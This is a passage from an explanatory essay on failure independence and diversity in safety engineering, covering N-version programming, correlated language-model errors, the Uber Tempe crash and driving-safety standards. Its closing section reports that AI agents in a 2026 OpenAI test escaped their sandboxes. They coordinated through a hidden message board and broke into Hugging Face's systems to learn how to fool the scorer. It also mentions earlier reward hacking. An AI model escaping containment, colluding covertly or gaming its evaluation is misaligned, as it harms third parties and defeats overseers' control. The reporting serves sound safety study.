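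*Debunking the idea of biological optimisation* (2024) goes further and argues that high robustness is incompatible with high efficiency. It describes evolution as the product of stress tests and says that plants are very robust because they are not very efficient. The desert seeds fit this description, since sprouting only half of them lowers the average yield from 5 to 2.95. But the loss can be small in other cases. In the simulated forests of Newman and colleagues, avoiding the largest fires reduced efficiency very little.

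### An immune system for computers

In 1994, the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest and colleagues turned the test in the thymus into an algorithm called negative selection. The program records patterns of normal activity, such as short strings of data from the files it protects. It then generates detectors at random and discards any that match a normal pattern. If one of the remaining detectors later finds a match, the program raises an alarm, so nobody has to describe an attack in advance. The researchers used the method to look for changes that viruses make to files, and later systems applied it to network traffic.

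The difficulty is how many detectors the program has to discard. Suppose a random detector has a 1% chance of matching any given pattern. The program then needs about 300 detectors for a 95% chance of noticing an abnormal pattern, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If there are 100 unrelated normal patterns, 37% of random detectors pass the test (0.99¹⁰⁰), so the program has to generate about 820 to keep 300. With 1,000 normal patterns, only one in about 23,000 passes, and the program has to generate about 7 million.

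Jungwon Kim and Peter Bentley reported a severe problem of this kind in 2001, when they applied negative selection to real network traffic. Researchers later found faster algorithms for some ways of matching patterns, but negative selection had another weakness. In 2005, Thomas Stibor and colleagues compared a version of it for numerical data with a one-class support vector machine, a standard method that learns a boundary around normal examples. The standard method needed only normal examples to become accurate, but negative selection also needed abnormal ones, which makes it much less appealing as a defence against unknown threats.

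In evolutionary computation, a program repeatedly changes a population of candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. Whitacre describes attempts to make these populations more adaptable by allowing more mutations that have no immediate effect, since such mutations seem to help organisms evolve. The extra mutations made little difference, which Whitacre attributes to a lack of degeneracy in the simulated systems. This explanation is consistent with the simulations of proteins, but it does not show that adding degeneracy would solve practical engineering problems.

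### Where the comparison breaks down

Natural selection prepares organisms mainly for threats like those their ancestors survived. Ten species of desert annuals cope with unreliable rain by keeping some seeds dormant, but the climate may also become drier. *Weather the storm by spreading your investments* (Ortiz-Ross, 2025) describes a study in which William Cuello and colleagues used 30 years of data to model how these plants would fare under predicted rainfall. In the model, all ten species became less abundant. Lower average rainfall did more harm than less reliable rain, because dormant seeds protect a species against bad years but still need good ones. Letting each species switch immediately to its best germination strategy helped only slightly.

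The immune system can deal with viruses that did not exist when the body made its receptors, because those receptors are random and some can fit the new virus. But a new virus still belongs to a familiar class of threat, and no T cell receptor protects against radiation or a fall. Similarly, randomly generated tests may find an unforeseen failure in a program, but only among the kinds of input the generator can produce.

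Selection can also remove protection that a population will need later, as it did with the "hares'" firebreaks in Zhou and colleagues' forest simulations. Most species that have ever lived are extinct, so the survivors are not a fair sample of how well evolution prepares living things for surprises.

The most serious difference is that evolution preserves lineages, not individuals. In the seed example, half of the seeds sprout and die in every bad year, yet the line still grows by more than 50% a year in the long run. A manufacturer could not defend an automated car that crashed by pointing out that other versions of its software had survived. Developers can instead let cars crash in simulation and keep the versions that do best. This spares the passengers, but the simulated cars encounter only the dangers that someone has built into the simulation.

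## Whether diverse programs and models fail independently

Planting several varieties of corn protects a country against losing its whole harvest only if the varieties have different weaknesses. N-version programming depends on the same condition. Several people or teams separately write the same program from one specification. A computer runs all N versions on each input, and a voter picks the output most of them agree on. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

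### Twenty-seven versions of one program

By the mid-1980s, the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310 and the railway signals around Gothenburg each used two separately written programs. The case for such systems assumed that separately written programs fail independently, but no experiment had properly tested this. Knight and Leveson reported such a test in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

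Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from those of a trusted reference program.

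The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not at a computer's limited precision. At least two programmers overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and all 37 of those failures occurred on inputs where the first version also failed. The students had apparently not copied from each other, since the shared faults involved programs from both universities. In a questionnaire, they named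 much the same parts of the problem as the most difficult.

Voting still helped a great deal. On average, a group of three versions failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single version. Had the versions failed independently, the figure for a group would have been about 1. However, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

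### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for years. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote the critics' objections and answer them.

The critics argued that the students had worked too casually and tested too little, and that disciplined development would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed far less often than those in the critics' published experiments. In one of those experiments, the average failure rate was 27%, although the test inputs may have been deliberately difficult.

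The critics also cited a study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which found only one identical pair among 82 faults. But a voter compares outputs, not faults, and two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The published UCLA papers did not test whether failures were independent. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, so the programmers had less freedom to produce different designs.

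The best evidence against the critics came from a NASA study of 20 programs, written by a method close to UCLA's. The study, whose team included John Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. The objection that Knight and Leveson's experiment was small is harder to dismiss. Their programs averaged 554 lines, whereas industrial systems can have a million, and they limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, a later paper that Michael Lyu, another of the critics, wrote with Cai and Vouk, still calls the correlation of faults a debatable topic.

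### Why separate work is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically why programmers who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. Imagine all the versions that programmers might write from a specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. This is the difficulty of the input. If two versions come from separate programmers, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

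chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared average is the value expected if failures are independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose each input in a hard 1% makes half of all versions fail, and each of the other 99% makes one version in 1,000 fail. The average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.6%. If versions failed independently, two versions would both fail on about 0.0036% of inputs. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.25 + 0.99 × 0.000001, or about 0.25%, which is about 70 times as high. When one version fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the chance that the other version also fails rises from 0.6% to 42%.

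Voting barely helps in this example. On the hard inputs, each version is as likely to fail as to succeed, so a majority vote fails half the time, whether it is among three versions or 21. The overall failure rate drops only from 0.6% to 0.5%, whereas three versions that failed independently would have a rate of 0.01%. If 60% of versions failed on each hard input instead of half, a vote among seven would do slightly worse than a single version.

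These numbers are deliberately extreme. Eckhardt and Lee considered a milder case, in which no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail and the average failure rate is 0.02%. A designer who assumed independence would use five versions to bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion, but would actually need 17. The model is less useful for predicting how reliable a particular new system will be, because measuring θ would take many more versions than anyone would normally write.

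### Making the differences deliberate

The formula assumes that all the programmers work in the same way and find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends it to versions developed by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the covariance between two methods' functions replaces the variance. This covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

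Suppose each method still has trouble with 1% of inputs, but not the same 1%. Each version still fails on 0.6% of inputs, but two versions from different methods both fail on only about 11 inputs in a million. They would both fail on 36 if their failures were independent, and two versions from the same method would both fail on 2,500. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* derives a similar result for hardware, where deliberate diversity can in theory make joint failures rarer than they would be if failures were independent.

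Using different kinds of sensors can make joint failures less likely. Aircraft designers fit instruments that estimate speed or altitude from different physical principles, and an automated car can combine a camera with radar because heavy rain affects them differently. Littlewood and colleagues describe this approach as widespread. The theory supports using different sensors, but does not show how much a given pair reduces joint failures. Two different sensors may still fail together if they share a power supply or send their data to one program that misinterprets both.

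### When an answer can be checked

Diversity is more valuable when a system can recognise a right answer. Dietterich connects the idea of a portfolio of methods with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's observation that people usually know several ways to do something and switch when one fails. Switching requires detecting the failure, and SATzilla, the program that chooses among logic solvers, can do this. Its solvers look for true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of constraints. The search may take hours, but anyone can check a proposed solution by going through the list once.

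A majority of wrong answers therefore cannot override a right one. If three solvers each solve 80% of problems independently, at least one will succeed on 99.2% of them, but a majority will succeed on only 89.6%. Independence alone cannot explain why SATzilla solved 92% and the best single solver about 80%, because SATzilla's result also depends on choosing the right solver within the time limit.

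Checking also makes correlated failures less harmful. In the example with 1% hard inputs, voting cannot reduce the failure rate below 0.5%, however many versions vote. If the system can check answers and needs only one correct answer, ten versions reduce the failure rate to about 0.001%, because the system fails only when all ten fail on the same hard input. When that happens, the input remains unsolved, but the system detects that it has no correct answer.

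Most software can check its answers only partly. A recovery block runs one version of a program, applies an acceptance test to the result, and switches to another version if the result fails. Littlewood and colleagues cite a 1985 experiment in which a recovery block with two versions masked about 70% of the failures that the main version would have caused. An image classifier that labels an animal a dog has no comparable test to check the label.

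### What disagreement between networks reveals

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, whose answers are combined by averaging or voting. The models may be neural networks that start from different random weights or train on different samples of the data. If they disagree about an input, the system can treat the disagreement as a sign that their answers are unreliable and ask a person. This is an alternative to scoring how unfamiliar the input is to a single model.

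The older two-program systems already worked this way. If the programs in the Gothenburg system disagreed, the signals turned red. If the outputs of the A310's programs differed too much, the system disconnected after a delay and backup procedures took over. Disagreement is most useful where such a safe fallback exists, because the system does not have to decide which program is right.

Comparing models cannot reveal mistakes that they all share. Suppose the programs in the 1% example give yes-or-no answers, so two versions that are both wrong always agree. Comparing two versions would then expose only 58% of the mistakes that either one makes, whereas it would expose more than 99% if they failed independently. The white dogs are a worse case, because networks that learn from the same photographs may all rely on colour. Starting the networks from different random points helps only where the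 training data allow them to reach different solutions.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Companies increasingly use one language model to check another, or combine answers from several. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much models' mistakes differ. They took existing results on two large sets of multiple-choice questions and, for pairs of models, looked at the questions both had answered wrongly.

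On one set, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. On the other set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people who err might cluster on them too. But an ensemble that votes will still return a wrong answer if enough of its models choose it, whatever the reason.

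Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. In the larger group of models, sharing a company was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with 7.6 points. These effects are small compared with the overall level of agreement, so choosing models from different companies removes only a small part of it. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture.

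Goel, Strüber and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually do so on 91%, halfway from 82% to 100%, the basic form of the measure gives them a similarity of 0.5. The full version also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

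Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explained little of the trend, although Eckhardt and Lee's theory might suggest that the hardest questions are responsible. The models in both studies are now old, and neither study shows whether the trend has continued.

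A model is a poor judge of another model that makes the same mistakes, because it marks their shared wrong answers as right. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same developer, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on a multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

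Similar models can also affect people who never choose to use them. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that use language models to rank 60 applicants for the same job and interview the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). If they all used the same model, 75% would get none. When the firms used a variety of models, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% doesn't measure mistakes, but it does show that firms using different models can give applicants far fewer independent chances than the number of firms suggests.

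### Programs written by AI

N-version programming used to cost roughly N times as much as writing one program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have cut the cost so much that people have started to experiment with many versions. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 programs from the original specification, and 48 passed the 200 tests. The table compares the results over a million inputs:

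| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Joint failures predicted by independence | about 126 | about 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of three programs that vote | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs failed together on fewer inputs than the students' programs did, yet voting helped them less, because the failures were concentrated in a minority of the possible groups of three. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 never failed. The rest must have failed about 416 times on average, which is nearly all of the 429 inputs with joint failures. This suggests that many of the programs shared much the same fault and the others did not have it.

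Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to parts of the specification that are ambiguous or especially hard. Knight and Leveson had believed that none of the shared faults in their experiment came from ambiguity. If a specification can be read in two ways, a program fails whenever its author's reading differs from the one used in the reference program, and a vote only shows which reading is more common. The agents may also have had similar habits because their models were trained on much of the same public code.

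Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks, using 12 models, five programming languages and three prompt styles on 224 programming-contest problems. They counted a program as reliable only if it passed every test for its problem. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, which would have brought reliability to roughly 95%. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain expected from independent failures.

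The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt. Manual inspection also showed that programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying fault. A team that asks one model for the same program in Python and in Rust may therefore get two programs that look different but share a mistake.

### Which differences help, and what they cost

Using different models is the best supported of these measures for AI-written code, although it achieves less than half of the possible gain. The evidence for using different architectures is weaker. In Kim and colleagues' data, models with different architectures made somewhat less similar errors, but such models may also differ in training data and other ways. Goel and colleagues found signs that even using Mamba, an architecture quite unlike the usual one, may not make a model's errors more distinct.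 Training data is a plausible cause of many shared errors, but comparing models from different companies cannot isolate its effect, because companies also differ in their methods and staff.

Diversity among programs does not protect against an error in the specification they all follow. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which two specifications were written independently in a formal language. The researchers compared them mathematically and repaired the faults they found before anyone wrote the programs. This uses diversity to find mistakes early instead of outvoting them later. Another project used three specification languages but had one person write all three specifications, so any misunderstanding of theirs could appear in every one.

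A cheaper option is to vary the input. Some faults appear only under very specific conditions, so a second copy of the same program may succeed if its input or internal state differs slightly. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software without synchronising them exactly. The second copy survived 82% of the failures caused by software. In an experiment with the 1986 programs, retrying with a slightly altered input worked almost every time for some faults and almost never for others. Varying the input is least likely to help with a blind spot, where similar inputs fail for the same reason.

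Choosing components for diversity can also mean accepting worse ones. In the hiring simulation, firms found the best applicants when each used a recent model from a different company. These models made more similar errors than randomly selected models did, but their higher accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

Keeping teams apart can also make it harder to catch mistakes in the requirements. Airbus used different software versions in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between software engineers and system engineers, who catch such mistakes by talking to each other. Both companies used different types of processor.

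## The 2018 Tempe crash and safety standards for automated driving

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, despite having different kinds of sensors: cameras, radar and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and no sensor reported a fault. The car still hit her at about 39 miles per hour because its software mispredicted her path and the human operator was not watching the road.

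Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table shows how the software labeled her and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
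|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

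According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane usually had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object labeled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. As Herzberg walked across the road, the software therefore treated her as a series of new objects that were standing still or travelling along the next lane.

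The software never labeled the victim a pedestrian, and even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. It did not assign pedestrians away from crosswalks a goal of crossing. It could still predict a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept the "pedestrian" label on them long enough.

### The last 1.2 seconds

The software planned to steer around Herzberg, but 1.2 seconds before the impact this was no longer possible. It then suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. After the delay, the software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but only if this would prevent a collision. Braking that hard would not have prevented it, so the car only sounded an alert and prepared to slow down gradually.

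The delay probably mattered less than it seems. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately within these limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 miles per hour. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 miles per hour. The car had lost much more time earlier, in the 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the emergency.

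The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off during automated driving. Uber's system and Volvo's used radars on the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British test centre, then staged the crash with a dummy, and the standard car avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

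The operator was the last safeguard. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

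### What Uber knew

People at Uber knew about most of these weaknesses. The company used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers during tests. Engineers had chosen the braking delay and had switched off Volvo's system. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. In the middle of that period, Uber reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

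The developers knew that people jaywalk, so the missing goal for jaywalkers was a gap in their model rather than in their knowledge. In Dietterich's drawing, a person crossing away from a crosswalk was well inside the known space but only partly inside the modelled space.

The interaction between two reasonable-looking rules is the best candidate for something nobody had imagined. The software discarded an object's history when its label changed, and it treated unidentified objects as stationary. Each rule does little harm on its own if labels rarely change and objects are soon identified. Together, they could make a moving person repeatedly appear stationary.

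Unlike a typical confident mistake, this one also came with signs of uncertainty. The label "other" meant that the software had not identified the object, and the label changed frequently. A cautious design would have slowed the car down, but Uber's software predicted that an object it could not identify would stay where it was.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow for jaywalking. When the company ran a later version on the sensor data from the crash, the software identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This suggests that the sensors had collected enough information to save her. It doesn't show how the software would handle a situation its engineers hadn't foreseen, because they knew about the crash when they wrote this version.

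### How ISO 21448 deals with unknown scenarios

An older standard for cars, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software fault. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that arise even though everything works as specified. It came four years after the crash and applies to production vehicles, but its terms fit the crash well. A "functional insufficiency" is a gap in the specification or a limit on performance, such as the missing goal for jaywalkers. A "triggering condition" is the circumstance that exposes it, such as a woman pushing a bicycle across the road.

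The standard sorts scenarios into four classes, which the Tempe tests can illustrate:

- Known and not hazardous: a pedestrian uses a crosswalk in daylight.
- Known and hazardous: heavy rain interferes with the sensors.
- Unknown and hazardous: a person's label keeps changing as she crosses the road.
- Unknown and not hazardous: an object that nobody has thought of appears, and the car handles it correctly.

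Developers can deal with known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the car drives. Uber, for example, did not test in heavy rain. The standard recommends looking for unknown ones with methods such as exploratory drives and long fleet tests. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 suggested methods for evaluating the remaining risk. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes how an unknown hazardous scenario becomes known once a test reveals it, so that developers can redesign the system and test it again. After the car goes on sale, they have to keep monitoring it for new problems.

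Nobody could tell when the search had found every unknown, so developers set an acceptance criterion, which defines how much risk is tolerable, and a validation target, which is the test result needed to show that the car meets it. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through the standard's example of an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason. The criterion is that this must not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Suppose human drivers cause one every 500,000 kilometres. By the rule of three, the test then has to cover about 1.5 million kilometres without the car braking for no reason. If it does so even once, it fails. Under the test that Betschinske and colleagues use, the developers can't make up for the failure by driving further, because this would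 raise the chance of passing a dangerous system.

The standard also allows a shorter test, because needless braking is often harmless. If another car is close behind in 20% of cases, and its driver fails to react in time in 10% of those, only 2% of events lead to a collision. The tolerable rate of needless braking is then 50 times higher, and the test distance falls to about 30,000 kilometres.

The shorter distance is only as reliable as the two percentages. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, object that such figures depend on the car being tested. A car that drives on motorways more, for instance, will have a lorry in front of it more often. Several kinds of behaviour can also cause the same harm, so developers have to add up the risks from each. Putze and colleagues point out that the standard does not require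 any of these calculations, since developers may evaluate all risks qualitatively. German rules nevertheless treat compliance with the standard as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

For highly automated cars, the test distances become impractical. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce them and found that none could fully replace road tests. The method also has a more basic limit, because developers calculate a separate target for each hazardous behaviour they have identified. Like SURF, the search tool for language models, it finds unforeseen triggers only for foreseen failures.

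The test routes must also include the conditions that matter. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles if every trip covered the full loop. Even if no one had died, that distance would have been enough to show only that the fleet's death rate was below about 500 times the human rate.

### Safety cases and feedback from the road

Putze and colleagues criticise ISO 21448 for having few binding requirements compared with UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020. UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. An independent assessor checks the argument. The standard gives developers long lists of hazards and pitfalls to consider, but it does not prescribe a test distance.

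UL 4600 also requires developers to test their assumptions after the vehicle is on the road, using safety performance indicators, which are measurements linked to particular claims in the safety case. A safety case for the Tempe tests would have had to claim that operators watch the road and take over in an emergency. A suitable indicator would have been the share of driving time that operators spent looking away from the road. A figure of 34% would have disproved the claim before anyone was hurt, but Uber seldom reviewed the recordings from the cameras it had pointed at its operators.

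An indicator can therefore show that an argument is wrong even if nobody has foreseen the accident that could result, but only if somebody has first written down the assumption it tests. Uber's engineers might not have listed "labels rarely change" as a safety claim, although counting the changes would have been easy.

### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her before stopping. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. The software had misidentified the collision as a side impact and not registered that she was under the car.

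Pulling over is normally a sensible response to a collision, because a car standing in traffic can cause another one. Engineers call such a fallback a minimal risk condition, a state that a vehicle should enter when it can't safely continue. Unlike the software in Tempe, which failed to respond to a danger in time, the software in San Francisco carried out a standard safety response that was dangerous in that situation.

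This is a problem for any design that relies on a safe fallback for surprises. A fallback is safe only under certain conditions, such as nobody being under the car, and the vehicle has to check for them. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. The change addresses this situation, but other fallbacks may be harmful in other situations.

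### Why fixing surprises one by one may be slow

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of UL 4600, argues that the number of different kinds of surprise matters as much as how often surprises occur. If a few kinds account for most of the risk, a fleet will soon encounter them all, and its developers can fix them. But when the risk is spread across a huge number of very rare kinds (a "heavy tail"), fixing one barely reduces the total risk.

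Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. If there are ten equally common kinds of surprise, each occurs once every 10 million miles. After 100 million miles, the fleet has met each kind about ten times, and its developers could have removed nearly all the risk. If there are instead 100,000 equally common kinds, each occurs once every 100 billion miles. After 100 million miles, the fleet has still met about 100 surprises, but nearly all of them are different. Fixing them all removes only 0.1% of the risk, and removing half would take about 69 billion miles.

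The Good–Turing method can help distinguish these two worlds by counting the kinds of surprise that appear exactly once in the fleet's records. Hardly any do in the first world, but nearly all do in the second, which means most of the risk there is still unseen.

The argument is weaker if one repair can prevent many kinds of surprise. Uber changed its software to keep an object's history after relabelling it, which could help with any moving object that is hard to identify, not just a person with a bicycle. Learned models may generalise in a similar way. But the Cruise recall was a narrower repair, and developers can't assume that every fix will generalise.

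### Near misses that leave no trace

Crash records can also omit unexpected failures that a fleet has already had. Suppose a car fails to detect a pedestrian, who jumps out of the way. The car's record shows an uneventful trip despite the near miss. The pedestrian prevented the accident, so the trip is not evidence that the car is safe.

Before the Tempe crash, Uber's software assigned no goal to jaywalkers, although operators met them routinely. Some of those encounters may have ended well only because the pedestrian waited or the operator braked. Uber's crash record still looked reassuring. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of these, and the test car hit something in only two.

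To find such cases, analysts can replay a recorded encounter in simulation and change what the other person does. For example, they can test whether the car would stop in time if a pedestrian kept walking instead of jumping aside. Volvo used a similar technique with 20 variations on Herzberg's movements. The result depends on what the analysts assume about the pedestrian. They also have to find the encounter first, which is hard if the car's software never detected anyone, but they can search the raw sensor recordings with a different detection program.

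### Do large fleets now learn fast enough?

The best evidence that they do comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In 2025, it compared 56.7 million miles of driving without a human at the wheel with estimated crash rates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Differences this large are hard to explain by chance, though Waymo made the comparison itself. The data can't show how the cars compare on deaths, because human drivers would have caused only about 0.6 deaths over that distance.

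Several events in 2025 and early 2026 show what such averages can miss. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after low-speed collisions with gates and chains. In December, it issued another recall because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Stopped school buses are common, and the problem had shown up quickly in the fleet's driving. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after Waymo had updated the software, which shows that a problem can be hard to fix even when it is easy to find.

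Later that month, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars blocked the streets. As in the Cruise accident, a cautious response caused the problem, but this time it affected many cars at once. Such correlated failures are worse in a large fleet.

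In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and federal regulators opened an investigation. Waymo said that the car had braked to below 6 miles per hour, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The figure for the human driver is also a counterfactual estimate, from the company's own model. It uses the car's approach speed, although a careful driver might have gone more slowly outside a school.

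The claim that large fleets learn fast enough is therefore well supported for common kinds of crash, but not for rare surprises. In Koopman's heavy-tailed world, 56.7 million miles would reveal only about 57 of the 100,000 kinds of surprise. We can't tell from a low crash rate whether the real world is like this. Fleet operators could provide better evidence by publishing how many of their surprises were of a kind they had seen before, and how often a repair prevented related failures.

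## The July 2026 break-in by AI agents and how organisations prepare for surprise

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a language model that can carry out long tasks by itself, for instance by running commands on a computer. The test, ExploitGym, gave each agent software with a known weakness, which the agent had to use to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone in sandboxes, sealed-off computers without internet access. It had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

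*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 records of single agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety research group. They found that the trouble usually began with tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave each other notes in an internal service for installing software. About 1,200 agents used the service as a message board. Some reached the internet and found login details of Hugging Face users there. About 700 agents joined the attack, which gave them control of parts of Hugging Face's systems.

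The agents' written reasoning suggests that most joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than mainly to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. However, they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

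OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms the role of the impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

### What people had foreseen

The sandboxes existed because people had foreseen that an agent might try to get out. People also knew that models cheat. About a decade earlier, OpenAI had described a program that learned to keep collecting the same targets in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of incidents of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies.

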